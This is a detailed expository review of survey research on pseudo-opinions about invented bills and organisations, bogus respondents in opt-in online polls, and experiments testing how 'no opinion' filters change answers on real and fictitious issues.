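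Knowledge had the opposite effect, and a weaker one. People who did better on the quiz were less likely to take a side, though this was clear only for the trade bill and doubtful for the monetary one. The quiz had just three questions, so it was a crude test, and a longer one might have shown a stronger effect. Interest and knowledge usually go together, so their opposite effects here are striking. The respondents most likely to take a side on a non-existent bill were those who claimed to follow politics closely but did not know much about it.

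In several American studies, respondents who claimed more interest in politics were also more likely to say they had voted when they had not. Claimed interest therefore partly measures how strongly someone feels that a good citizen should keep up with politics, and people who feel this strongly will be reluctant to say "don't know".

The interest effect does not distinguish the two accounts. Sturgis and Smith took it as support for the imputed-meaning account, arguing that disengaged people would be unlikely to look for meaning in the title. But people who feel they ought to have a view may study the title for clues or pick a side at random, and either way they will answer more often than people who are indifferent.

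Schooling made a difference in America but not in Britain. The findings may still be compatible, because the American researchers used schooling largely as a stand-in for political knowledge, which did matter in Britain. The American gap by schooling also disappeared whenever people had an easy way to decline, and the middle answer, "neither", may have acted as a mild filter by giving British respondents one.

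### The educational contribution

Fifteen years before the British study, *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research* (Strack, Schwarz and Wänke, 1991) reported the kind of experiment that Sturgis and Smith recommended. Strack and his colleagues asked German university students what they thought of introducing an "educational contribution". No such policy existed, and the questionnaire did not explain the phrase, which could mean money that students pay or money that students receive.

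Some students had first estimated how much American universities charge in tuition fees. (German universities were free at the time.) Others had first estimated how much financial support the Swedish government gives each student. Those asked about Swedish grants were more favourable to the "educational contribution" than those asked about American fees. When asked afterwards what they thought the contribution was, the students gave definitions that fitted the estimate they had made first.

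The opening question was assigned at random, so the two groups of students should otherwise have been alike, and only the opening question can have caused the difference. Students who picked answers by chance, even with a bias toward one answer, would not have been affected by whether the previous question was about Sweden. The habit of agreeing can't explain the difference either, since people with that habit were equally likely to be in either group. And because the students said what they had understood, researchers don't have to infer their guesses from the pattern of their votes, as Sturgis and Smith had to do with aid and debt.

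If a friend who has been talking about Swedish student grants asks what you think of an "educational contribution", you naturally assume that the subject hasn't changed. In a second study, Strack and colleagues found that how people interpret two questions can depend on whether they see them as belonging together. A respondent who treats a questionnaire as a conversation will look for the meaning of an obscure question in whatever came just before it.

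This is cleaner evidence that people use clues than the polls that named a president, because the clue did not indicate whom to side with. It is weaker evidence about people who have only a title to work from. The two studies involved 123 students in total, and students are used to answering questions on things they half understand. Fees and grants were also close to their own interests. A retired farmer asked about the Monetary Control Bill has less to go on and less reason to try. A later German survey, which timed people's answers to questions about invented organisations, casts doubt on whether most people search for a meaning.

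Still, imputed meaning explains the answers about the two bills and the "educational contribution" better than random answering does. The answers vary with confidence in government, party and the preceding question, which random answers would not do. Smith thought that some people answered blindly to hide their ignorance, but a few of them in any sample would not disturb these patterns.

### What such an answer measures

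Fritz Strack later described the ordinary view of surveys, in which people can look inward and read off their own attitudes, so that an answer reports a "true value" plus some error. Strack (1994) pointed out in *Zur Psychologie der standardisierten Befragung* that this requires the attitude to exist already and the person to know what it is. Respondents had no existing attitude to the Agricultural Trade Bill, so their answers can't measure one, however carefully they thought.

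An answer may still measure something else. Strack compared social research to testing with litmus paper, where the colour matters only as a sign of the acid that caused it. An answer on the Monetary Control Bill also has causes, including what the person thinks the bill would do and what they think of that effect. The pollster records only the combined result.

Suppose 100 people take a side. Sixty think the bill is meant to hold down prices, and 90% of them support it. The other 40 think it means cuts in public spending, and 25% of them support it. The poll result will be 64% in favour (54 people plus 10). It would be the same if all 100 had thought of prices and 64 of them had supported the bill. Now suppose that after a month of news about spending cuts the groups are reversed, with 40 thinking of prices and 60 of spending. Support drops to 51%. A newspaper could report a sharp fall in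 support, although the bill does not exist and nobody has changed their mind about prices or spending.

Asking the same people again later would not reveal the problem, because someone who takes "monetary control" to mean lower prices will probably take it the same way two years later and give the same answer. Smith expected imputed answers to show some consistency of this kind. In a panel like Converse's, such a person would look like one of the minority with a real view on monetary control, though their real view would be about prices.

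Sturgis and Smith accepted that people were not answering at random, but they still saw a problem for ordinary polls, because people presumably also guess at the meaning of real proposals that they have barely heard of. This seems right, though a real proposal usually comes with more clues than a title, so guesses about it are more often correct. For example, a voter who supports a "sugar tax" without having read about it has probably guessed correctly what it is.

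Even when people clearly have an attitude, a survey may not simply record it. Strack cites a German study in which people rated their satisfaction with life at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.60. People certainly have some feeling about their own lives, but they seem to form the rating when asked, partly from whatever happens to be on their minds. Answers about an invented bill differ because people have no earlier feeling about the bill to draw on.

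Pollsters can ask people what they were judging. The British interviewers in 2008 learned from one follow-up question that most people who answered "neither" had no opinion, and the German students could say what they thought an "educational contribution" was. If someone answers "support" and then says the bill is about overseas aid, that is good evidence of a view on overseas aid.

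## Six invented organisations in a German online survey

Most of the evidence that people guess at the meaning of an invented item comes from surveys with an interviewer, whose presence may make people think harder or try to look as if they are. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, expected that people answering alone online would not bother to work out what an unfamiliar name meant, and they timed the answers to test this.

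In August 2019 researchers asked 1,288 members of a German online panel, a pool of people who answer surveys for small payments, about 14 organisations. Eight existed, including Greenpeace, the United Nations and the German armed forces, and the researchers had invented the other six. Each name appeared on its own screen, and respondents said whether their opinion of it was mostly positive or mostly negative. A random half of the sample could also answer "don't know". The other half saw only the two opinions and could skip a name by clicking "continue", but the researchers did not point this out. At the end, the researchers told all respondents which organisations were invented.

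The table gives the percentage of each half who rated the invented ones.

| Invented body | Positive, no "don't know" | Negative, no "don't know" | Positive, "don't know" offered | Negative, "don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69 | 17 | 48 | 15 |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65 | 13 | 32 | 9 |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33 | 33 | 12 | 12 |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
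| World Space Agency | 39 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 23 | 17 | 3 | 4 |

Without "don't know", 86% of people had an opinion of the Environmental Court, and 63% still had one when the option was there. For the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation the figures were 40% and 7%. Anyone can guess that an environmental court has to do with protecting the environment, whereas Herbert Schmaar could be anybody. On average across the six names, the option cut the share with an opinion from about two thirds to about 30%. (The effect of the same option on questions about real issues is a separate matter.)

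Subtracting one half's answers from the other's gives a rough idea of how the floaters answered. On the Environmental Court, they made up about 23% of the public and split 21 to 2 in favour. On the German Nuclear Forum they split 21 to 21, and on the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation 20 to 13. If they had answered at random or out of a habit of answering positively, the split would not have changed so much from one name to the next.

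### Timing the answers

The survey software recorded the time between the page loading and the respondent's answer. This time serves as a stand-in for how much the respondent thought, which researchers cannot observe. *Response Latency Measurement in Surveys* (Mayerl, 2013) cites experiments in which people took longer when they considered more information or when their information was inconsistent. Someone who reads "Prague Energy Transition Initiative", wonders what it does and decides it is probably good should take longer than someone who clicks the nearest option. Pseudo-opinions should therefore be slow if they mostly come from careful guessing and quick if they come from satisficing.

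Some people read slowly, so raw times would be misleading. The researchers split each time into the person's average over the six invented names and the difference between that average and the time for the particular name. If Anna averages two seconds, Bernd averages five, and both take three and a half seconds over the German Nuclear Forum, that is slow for Anna and quick for Bernd. Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations such as schooling or eyesight, which stay the same from one screen to the next.

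The researchers then estimated how each part was related to the chance of giving an opinion, allowing for differences between the six names and for whether "don't know" was on the screen. When people took a second longer than their own average, they were about one percentage point less likely to give an opinion. People who averaged a second longer than others were three to four points less likely to give one.

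Andersen and colleagues concluded that the usual account of imputed meaning, in which respondents work hard to figure out what an obscure act might be, does not fit online surveys. The average answer took about three seconds, and nine in ten took less than five and a quarter. But the results differed between the names, which convinced them that people were reading. They thought that most people guess a meaning quickly and with little effort, from the first association the name brings to mind, and that many give up when nothing comes to mind. This is mild satisficing, in which people go through all the steps of answering but hurry each one. The researchers found this troubling because they doubted that such hasty answers, especially the fastest, reflect a valid opinion.

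### Small effects and other reasons for speed

The conclusion that people guess with little effort seems right, but most of the support for it comes from the effect of the organisations' names and from how short all the response times were. The link between speed and opinions adds little. A typical answer was about two seconds faster or slower than the person's own average, which would change the chance of an opinion by about two percentage points. Offering "don't know" changed that chance by 35 points or more, and swapping the Environmental Court for the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation changed it by more than 50.

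The researchers also repeated the analysis within 25 subgroups, by sex, age, schooling, employment and so on. Comparing people with themselves gave a clear result in only four. One of these was German citizens, who were nearly the whole sample, and two others, retired people and people born before 1962, must largely have been the same people. Small effects are often hard to detect in small groups, but the result wasn't clear among men or among women either, and each made up about half the sample. Comparing quick people with slow people gave a clear result in 14 subgroups, but this is weaker evidence because the two may differ in many other ways.

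Another problem is that each person's average response time in the 2019 survey came from the six invented names themselves. Mayerl, one of the researchers, had earlier measured people's usual speed with simple factual questions, such as their year of birth and whether they were vegetarian. A slow average in the 2019 survey could mean that someone reads slowly or that they spent time wondering about every name.

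The chance of a pseudo-opinion fell as people's average time rose, but began to rise again among very slow people. In the published estimates, the turning point is an average of roughly five or six seconds per name, and few people were that slow. Andersen and colleagues therefore accept that both accounts may be true, with a small number of people who really do puzzle out a meaning. They had given this possibility more weight in conference slides on the same survey, *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys* (2020), which reported evidence for both accounts. The slides also raised the possibility that a quick opinion is "not completely meaningless" when the name contains an obvious clue.

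Some quick answers about the invented organisations may well have come from real attitudes to related subjects. In Mayerl's theory, a quick answer can follow a passing cue or a habit, or it can come from an attitude the person has ready. Nobody can have a ready attitude to the German Nuclear Forum, because it is invented, but many Germans have one to nuclear power. An opponent of nuclear power may need only a second to disapprove of the forum, while someone who has never thought about reactors may hesitate and then skip the question. Here the quicker response is the one based on an existing attitude. The researchers allowed for some names being easier for everybody, but their method can't allow for a name that is easy for one person and puzzling for another.

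Admitting ignorance may also be slow. Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Fast Times and Easy Questions*, review research in which "don't know" and similar replies took longer than any others, and people with unstable opinions took longer to answer than people with firm ones. If "don't know" replies were also slow in the German survey, opinions would look quick only by comparison. In the half of the sample without a "don't know" option, people who wanted to decline had an extra reason to be slow, since they first had to discover that "continue" would let them. The link between speed and opinions was indeed weaker in the half with the option, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

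Researchers studying real issues had often interpreted response times the opposite way, taking a quick answer as a sign of a strong attitude and a slow one as a sign of a non-attitude. A 2003 University of Stuttgart research report, *Können Nonattitudes durch die Messung von Antwortreaktionszeiten ermittelt werden?* ("Can we measure nonattitudes by response reaction time?"), tested this in telephone interviews with about 2,000 people and found that neither interpretation holds in general. Response time depends on both how easily an attitude comes to mind and how carefully the person is thinking. People also spend much of that time reading the question, as Yan and Tourangeau found in four web surveys.

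The respondents were also paid to take surveys, and such people may hurry more than others. Andersen and colleagues reply that most online surveys recruit in the same way, and that they allowed for how many surveys each person had completed in the past year. If experienced respondents rushing for the payment had produced the result, we would expect the contrast between quick and slow people to be strongest among those who had taken the most surveys. It was strongest among those who had completed ten or fewer. This check covers only hurrying, though, and some paid respondents do much worse things than hurry.

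### Respondents who click on anything

The figures from the German online survey are far higher than those interviewers have usually obtained. In 1996 the sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband had interviewers ask people in Dresden what they thought of nine politicians, two of them invented. Reuband (2000) reports in *„Pseudo-Opinions“ in Bevölkerungsumfragen* that 7% rated each of the invented men in person, and 13% and 15% did so by telephone. The interviewers did not offer "don't know", and neither did the screens shown to half of the online sample. The invented names, Volker Kutschke and Dieter Köstritz, had about as little meaning as Herbert Schmaar, although Köstritz is also an East German beer, yet 40% of the online sample rated the foundation.

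The comparison is loose because a politician is different from a foundation, and because an interviewer can record "I don't know him", whereas the online respondents had no obvious way to say so. Some of them may also not have been trying to answer at all. *Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird* (Leiner, 2019) distinguishes pseudo-opinions, which come from people who are unable to give a valid answer, from meaningless answers, which come from people who are unwilling to give one. Pollsters call the worst cases *bogus respondents*, people who make no effort to be truthful and want only to finish and collect the reward.

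They are mainly a problem for *opt-in* surveys, which anyone can sign up to take. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, five automated accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month, while someone cheating on Pew's panel, whose members are picked at random from home addresses, could make about $22.

In the Pew report *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tried three ways of detecting such respondents in a survey of 11,114 American adults held just after the 2024 presidential election. One was to ask trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Six per cent claimed to use Fizzypress, a website Pew had made up; 9% to have received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920; 8% to have served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built; and 10% to have visited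 the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent answered yes to at least one trap question.

The second method was a commercial screening service, which asked people a few test questions and checked their devices before the survey began. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one of its checks. The third was to ask for people's names and addresses and look them up in a file of registered voters, which would have removed 64% of the sample.

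The older remedy is to look for people who finish too fast, but Mercer reports that this misses most bogus respondents. Leiner had found it more useful. He asked some volunteers to imagine that they cared only about the prize draw, and completion time was the best way to identify them. But no measure he tried, including completion time, could detect people who were deliberately faking. In a German panel recruited at random, Rettig and Blom (2024) found that speed was closely related to attention, but that a fixed time limit was unsuitable as the only test of attention. Response times therefore can't show how many of the 1,288 Germans were bogus respondents.

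Mercer could not directly observe who was bogus either, so he checked how the answers changed after each method removed the respondents it flagged. Before any screening, 7% of adults said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare experiences. Trap questions cut this to 1% and the screening service to 2%. Matching to the voter file raised it to 12%, because it removed people who refused to give their names, and most of them were genuine.

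The order of the answers also mattered less after screening. When the answer that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally came first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it came second. Screening out people who fell for the trap questions cut this nine-point gap to four, so bogus respondents can move an ordinary political result by several points. In the unscreened sample, the presidential vote was tied at 48% each, close to the true result, but screening put Kamala Harris three points ahead. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had hidden this error because they tended to say they had voted for the winner.

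The distortion is worst for rare things. If 2% of adults use a website and another 6% of the sample claim to use everything, the poll will show about 8%, and most of the people counted as users won't use the site. In earlier work, Pew found errors nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the public as a whole, largely because bogus respondents often claim to belong to those groups.

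The German survey had no trap question, but the one about the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation comes close to being one. People who click on an opinion whatever the question would have rated the foundation even with "don't know" on the screen, and only 7% of respondents did. People choosing at random among the three answers would have rated it two times in three, so they could have made up at most about 10% of the sample. Such respondents could explain all of the 7%, which is similar to the share that each of Pew's traps caught, but hardly any of the 63% who rated the Environmental Court with "don't know" on offer.

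This limit doesn't apply to someone who chooses "don't know" when it is offered and otherwise clicks on anything to get to the next page. Such people may account for a good part of the drop from 40% to 7%. They are less likely to explain why the floaters approved of the Environmental Court by about ten to one but divided evenly on the Nuclear Forum, since people who hadn't read the names would have answered much the same way on both.

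Reuband concluded from the Dresden interviews that polls should be treated with caution when fewer than 15% of people claim to know a politician, because about as many would claim to know an invented one. In online surveys, this threshold depends on the name and on the answers offered. If "don't know" is shown as an option and 7% of an opt-in sample give an opinion, there may be no real opinions among them.

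## Early experiments with no-opinion filters

Any filter that produces more "don't know" answers improves a poll about an invented law, but on a real issue it may also lose some opinions that people really held. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who also asked Americans about the two obscure bills, ran the best-known early experiments with filters on real issues. They published the results in 1978 and again in a 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*.

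One of their questions was whether the local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a guide to the book for questionnaire designers, reports that when interviewers offered only those two answers, 6.8% of respondents volunteered that they didn't know. When interviewers added "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0% said they didn't have enough. The added wording is a quasi-filter, and the difference implies that about 22% of the public were floaters on this question.

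The size of the change was typical. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that a full filter in these experiments usually raised "don't know" by 20 to 25 percentage points. The Cincinnati researchers who invented the Public Affairs Act found a similar rise on real issues, though it was much smaller on a very familiar topic and much larger on an unfamiliar one.

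A regular national survey also asked Americans about the harshness of the courts, without a filter, and about 7% gave no answer. College-educated people were more likely to do so than people with little schooling, which is unusual for a real issue. Smith suspected that many of those who gave no answer were liberals torn between their usual sympathies and their worry about crime, and found that the group did take liberal positions on several other questions. If he was right, these people had plenty of thoughts about the courts. The words "enough information" would give them a respectable reason not to take a side, but nobody knows how many of the extra 22% chose that option for this reason.

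### What stayed the same

Pollsters usually drop the "don't know" answers before they report a result. When Schuman and Presser did so, the balance between the two sides was in most cases about the same with a filter as without one, though they concluded that filtering could "on occasion" change it significantly. Filtering also had little effect on the differences between men and women, or between more and less educated people.

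This was reassuring for analysts, who often assume that a change of wording may shift the totals but will not change the relationships between answers. Schuman and Presser called this assumption "form-resistant correlation". But it was also puzzling, because if filters screen out people who have no view, the remaining respondents' opinions on one issue should better predict their opinions on a related one. Schuman and Presser found a significant change in such correlations in only some cases. In one case the correlation was stronger with a filter, and in another it was weaker.

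### What the experiments could say about floaters

As in any split-ballot experiment, Schuman and Presser could not identify individual floaters. They could estimate how the floaters as a group had answered, by the same subtraction as for the invented German organisations, but the estimate is imprecise. Suppose that 500 people hear each version, and that 48% are in favour without a filter and 37% with one. By subtraction, floaters in favour make up 11% of the public. But both percentages have sampling error, and the margin on the difference is about six points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The estimate for floaters against is about as uncertain, so a group that seems to divide evenly may lean heavily one way.

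The subtraction also assumes that a filter only turns some opinions into "don't know". If it leads some people to think harder and change sides, the method wrongly counts them as floaters. The method also can't show whether the same people float on every issue, which would suggest a habit, or different people float on each, which would suggest that floating depends on what they know.

For similar reasons, an unchanged balance is only limited evidence that floaters divide the way other respondents do. On the courts question, floaters gave about a quarter of the unfiltered answers (22 points out of 93). If their division had differed by ten points from everyone else's, removing them would have moved the overall balance by only about two and a half points. In a survey of ordinary size, that shift would not have been statistically significant.

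### Stronger and weaker filters

In 1983 the Cincinnati group, Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber, compared different wordings of the full filter. The mildest asks people whether they have an opinion on the subject. Stronger ones ask whether they have thought, heard or read enough about it to have an opinion. The stronger the wording, the more people said no. The group thought this was because stronger filters do more to encourage "don't know" answers.

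Hippler and Schwarz (1988), in *"No Opinion"-Filters*, thought that this described the result without explaining it. The usual explanation is that a filter relieves the pressure to answer by showing that "don't know" is acceptable. This doesn't require an interviewer. Bishop, Hippler and colleagues (1987), in *A comparison of response effects in self-administered and telephone surveys*, found that a "no opinion" option worked as well on paper as by telephone among students in both Cincinnati and Mannheim, whether the question was about Arab-Israeli relations or an invented trade act. But if permission were all that mattered, a stronger filter should have no more effect than the mildest one.

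Hippler and Schwarz proposed that people also take a filter as a hint about the questions that will follow. Someone who hears "Have you thought enough about this to have an opinion?" may conclude that the researcher wants only well-informed views and will ask a series of hard questions. A person with a general leaning, who would otherwise have answered "agree" or "disagree", may then decline to give an opinion.

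To test this, they gave 320 students at the University of Illinois a questionnaire with the statement that the Russians were basically trying to get along with America. One group only had to consider the statement. The others also saw one of three filters. All the students then said what they expected the researcher to ask next.

| | No filter | "No opinion" among the answers | "Do you have an opinion on this?" | "Have you thought enough about this issue to have an opinion on it?" |
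|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further questions expected | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| Expected difficulty (higher is harder) | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Expected to know enough (higher is likelier) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The strongest filter differed from the other two on all three measures. The quasi-filter and the mild full filter differed clearly only in the number of questions students expected. In a smaller study in Mannheim on the treatment of terminally ill patients, 104 business students also expected more and harder questions after a strong filter than after a weak one.

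These experiments tested expectations and don't show that the expectations caused anyone to say "no opinion". Students who had to guess how many questions would follow may have thought about it far more than a person surveyed by telephone would. Still, the hypothesis can be tested. If people decline because they expect a hard task, they should be willing to answer an easy question when they are asked one.

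### Asking the people who had declined

To identify the floaters, Hippler and Schwarz took the unusual step of asking everyone the main question, however they had answered the filter. In autumn 1986 interviewers telephoned 336 adults in Mannheim for a survey on cable television, and told them that some people thought horror videos harmful to teenagers and others did not. Without a filter, 3% said they didn't know how harmful the videos were. When interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion on the issue, 7% said no, and when interviewers asked whether they had "thought much about this issue", 25% said no.

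All of those who had said no then answered the main question. This could be because the filter had put them off, or because they felt pressed to answer after the interviewer ignored their first reply. Another weakness of the strong filter is that a man who truthfully says he hasn't thought much about horror videos may still have an opinion of them. A good part of the difference between 7% and 25% could come from people who took the question literally.

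Only 35 people had declined and then answered, but their answers were not like the others'.

| Effect of horror videos on teenagers | Said no to the filter (35 people) | Others (291 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | 29% | 56% |
| Harmful | 37% | 34% |
| Somewhat harmful | 31% | 9% |
| Not at all harmful | 3% | 1% |

If the 35 had picked among the four answers at random, about nine would have said "not at all harmful", but only one did. They seem to have shared the general view that such videos do harm but held it more mildly, as one might expect of people who hadn't thought much about it. However, three of the four answers assumed some harm, so anyone without a view who chose a safe-sounding answer would probably have chosen one of those.

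The table also shows that floaters can differ from everyone else without changing the total much. Only 29% of the 35 floaters said "very harmful", compared with 56% of the others, a very large gap for a poll. But the share among all 326 people was 53%, and dropping the floaters would have raised it by only three points.

Hippler and Schwarz suspected that the 35 had declined because they knew their milder view was unusual and did not want to defend it through a string of questions. A year later they tested this on 165 adults in and around Heidelberg, with a question on leaded petrol, and also asked what respondents thought the majority wanted. As before, the 10% who had said they had no opinion still answered when the interviewer asked. But they placed themselves almost exactly where they placed the majority, while the people who had claimed an opinion thought the majority disagreed with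 them. This was the opposite of what Hippler and Schwarz had predicted. It fits better with the idea that people without a view, if pressed, go along with what they think the majority wants.

About 16 people are too few to settle that. Their average answer, 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, was also close to the midpoint, as might be expected of people without an opinion. Hippler and Schwarz drew no firm conclusion about what floaters are, but they recommended the quasi-filter as the best compromise because it lets people decline to give an opinion without discouraging those who are only slightly unsure from answering.

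### Do the differences in wording last?

*Public opinion without opinions?* (Van de Maat, 2019) describes a much larger experiment, which suggests that people learn what a filter means. In autumn 2011, 29,333 members of a Dutch television news programme's online panel each answered one of seven versions of a questionnaire. Some versions had a weak full filter, some a strong one and some none.

On the first question, about differences in income, 17% to 19% said no to the strong filter and 8% to the weak one. The gap was similar on the second question, about welfare benefits. It nearly vanished on later questions, and when people were asked whether the father of the future Queen Máxima could attend the coronation, more said no to the weak filter than to the strong one. Over the whole questionnaire, about 6% said no to the strong filter and 5% to the weak one. Van de Maat suggested that respondents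 had learned how the format worked.

If so, this supports Hippler and Schwarz. People who have met the strong filter twice know that only one or two short questions follow, so it no longer alarms them. If the strong wording had been identifying people who hadn't thought enough about a subject, it should have kept doing so on later subjects. But many people may also have felt poorly informed about the subjects of the opening questions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its place in the questionnaire.

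The rates were far below Schuman and Presser's, probably in part because the panel's members had volunteered to answer questions about current affairs. Offering "don't know" without a separate filter produced about as many non-answers as a full filter did, although the early experiments had generally found that full filters produced more.

The majority opinion hardly ever changed. In all seven versions, between 72% and 80% of those who answered opposed leaving the euro and returning to the guilder. Van de Maat inferred that the people who dropped out were much like those who stayed. However, with around 4,000 people in each group, the eight-point range is too wide to be chance, so the wording did affect the size of the majority. Even identical results would not show whether the people who dropped out had opinions.

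### Why the balance of opinion cannot settle the dispute

In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 people hold a view on a proposal, 180 for it and 120 against, and the other 700 have no view. Without a filter, all 300 answer, and so do 490 of the 700. Those 490 favour the proposal by two to one because it sounds like a good thing. With a filter, only 70 of the 700 give an opinion, again two to one in favour, but the filter also discourages 60 of the 300 who do have a view from answering, 36 of them for and 24 against.

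| | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real views for | 180 | 144 |
| Real views against | 120 | 96 |
| Non-attitudes for | 327 | 47 |
| Non-attitudes against | 163 | 23 |
| Total answers | 790 | 310 |
| Support among those who answer | 64% | 62% |
| Share of answers that are non-attitudes | 62% | 23% |

The filter lowers support by only two points, although it changes the answers behind that figure from mostly non-attitudes to mostly genuine opinions. It removes 420 non-attitudes, but also a fifth of the genuine opinions.

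Suppose instead that all 790 people who answered the unfiltered question held a real view, 507 for and 283 against. The filter sounds demanding and puts off 480 of them, 316 supporters and 164 opponents, which leaves 310 answers. The pollster sees exactly the same numbers as in the first case, 64% of 790 in favour without the filter and 62% of 310 with it. But the filter, which did mostly good in the first case, has here done only harm, because everyone it removed had a real opinion.

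A change in the balance would also fail to show whether the filter had removed real opinions. If the people without a view had divided evenly, support would have been 54% without a filter and 58% with one. But a filter that put off hesitant opponents more than hesitant supporters could produce the same rise, even if every answer it removed was real. The balance moves when floaters lean differently from other people, whether or not they hold real opinions.

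The correlations that Schuman and Presser examined are more informative, at least if people without a view answer at random. Suppose the pollster also asks about a related proposal, the same 300 people have views on both, and their answers to the two correlate at 0.6. Random answers weaken the correlation roughly in proportion to their share of the total. The pollster would find a correlation of about 0.23 without a filter, when 38% of the answers are real, and about 0.46 with one, when 77% are. If all 790 people had real views, the correlation would be about 0.6 either way. A filter that mainly removed random answers should therefore have consistently strengthened the correlations, but Schuman and Presser did not find that.

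This counts more against the coin-flip account than against filters, because answers given without an existing opinion need not be random. If people guess what both proposals mean and judge them by the same general outlook, their answers will agree even if they had no earlier view of either. Removing these people would leave the correlation about the same.

Filters can also be tested on reliability, which is roughly how far people would give the same answers again if nothing had changed. In *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, McClendon and Alwin (1993) tested whether filtered questions were more reliable, using split-ballot experiments in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. According to Schaeffer and Presser's 2003 review of research on question wording, McClendon and Alwin found no evidence of an improvement. That is less surprising given Converse's panel, where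 the people who kept changing their answers had all passed a full filter.

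## Nine experiments on whether filters discourage real opinions

*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) made the best-known case that filters discourage people from reporting real opinions. It applied checks like McClendon and Alwin's to nine experiments from three household surveys. Its thirteen authors include Jon Krosnick, who had applied the idea of satisficing to surveys, and Stanley Presser, who worked with Howard Schuman on the early filter experiments.

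If a filter works as its supporters hope, it removes only people who have no view and would otherwise have answered blindly. The remaining answers should then be better than the answers to an unfiltered question. They should be more stable, because people with a view will usually give it again, and more sensible, because they will react to things that bear on it, such as the cost of a plan. If the remaining answers are no better, the filter has removed answers as good as the ones it kept.

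### "Don't know" as a shortcut

The rival explanation is that many people who choose "don't know" are satisficing. Most people have some thoughts relevant to a question about, say, defence spending, but these may conflict, and turning them into an answer takes work. At the extreme, people don't search their memories at all, and "don't know" suits them because it can't be wrong.

On this account, a filter lets people admit that they have no view, but it also gives those who have one a respectable way to avoid working it out. They would use it most often when they find such thinking hard, are tired, or don't care whether they answer well.

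The argument also depends on people thinking the question through when "don't know" isn't offered. Someone determined not to think can just as easily pick "increase" or "decrease" at random, in which case dropping the filter only replaces an honest "don't know" with a meaningless answer. The tests of whether answers are stable and sensible are meant to show whether people think or answer at random.

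### Answers given twice

One of the surveys was the 1989 pilot for the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys of voters. The researchers asked the same people the same questions twice. Offering some respondents a no-opinion option raised the share who took no side by 4 to 12 percentage points.

Stability over time, on a scale that works like the correlations in Converse's panel, was 0.73 among people who had a "don't know" option and gave an opinion anyway, compared with 0.70 among people who did not have the option. The filter therefore removed a fair number of answers but made the rest only slightly more stable.

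Krosnick and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how large the gap of 0.03 should have been if the extra answers reflected no real opinion. They replaced the "no opinion" responses with random answers and recalculated stability for the whole group. It fell to 0.59, so people without the option should have scored about 0.59 if all the extra answers had been random, but these people actually scored 0.70.

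The simulated figure is about a fifth lower than 0.73, as one would expect if about one pair of answers in five contained a random one. The actual drop was only about a fifth as large as the simulated drop. Taken at face value, this means that perhaps one in five of the extra answers was random and the rest were as steady as other people's.

This is good evidence that floaters do not all answer at random, but many of them could still be guessing. If 300 people had answered each version of a single question, the difference between the two figures would have had a margin of error of about 0.08, so a true drop of 0.07, half of what the simulation predicted, would easily fit the data. Averaging over several questions narrows the margin, but it would take a much larger survey to tell whether a fifth or a third of the floaters were guessing.

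### Voting on an oil spill

The survey with the most elaborate design came out of the legal dispute over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Prince William Sound in 1989. The State of Alaska commissioned it to estimate what the damage was worth to Americans, most of whom would never see the place. The survey used *contingent valuation*, in which researchers ask people whether they would pay a certain amount for something that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline.

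In 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, asked a panel whether such surveys were reliable enough to use in assessing damages. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow led the panel, and Schuman was a member. In 1993 it answered yes, with qualifications, and advised researchers to present the question as a referendum, in which people vote for or against a plan at a stated cost in taxes. It also advised letting people choose not to vote. Real voters can stay at home, and the panel thought an explicit "no opinion" answer would relieve the pressure on people who did not understand the question well.

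Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1995) tested the advice in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*, using the Alaska questionnaire, which several of them had written. The study supplied one of the three surveys in the 2002 paper. In 1993, interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago questioned 1,182 adults in their homes. They spent about 20 minutes describing Prince William Sound, the harm the oil had done, and a plan to prevent another such spill by sending escort ships with the tankers. They then asked how the respondent would vote if the plan added a one-time payment of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random, to the household's income tax. Some respondents could only vote for or against, and others could also say they would not vote.

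Across the whole survey, the "would not vote" option raised the share of people who took no side from 4.7% to 17.2%. The figures Carson and colleagues published for the 622 people who voted aloud are enough to work out how the floaters would have voted.

| | For or against only | "Would not vote" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the plan | 53% | 52% |
| Voted against | 41% | 30% |
| Would not vote, or not sure | 7% | 18% |

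Nearly all of the floaters seem to have come from the "against" side, whereas in most of the early experiments on filters the balance between the two sides hardly changed. Here a pollster who dropped everyone without a vote would have found 56% in favour without the option and 63% with it, which would have made the plan look more popular and therefore more valuable. Schuman suggested counting the non-voters as opponents to avoid this, and Carson and colleagues found that doing so left the estimates almost unchanged. The median household would pay about $46 on either form of the question.

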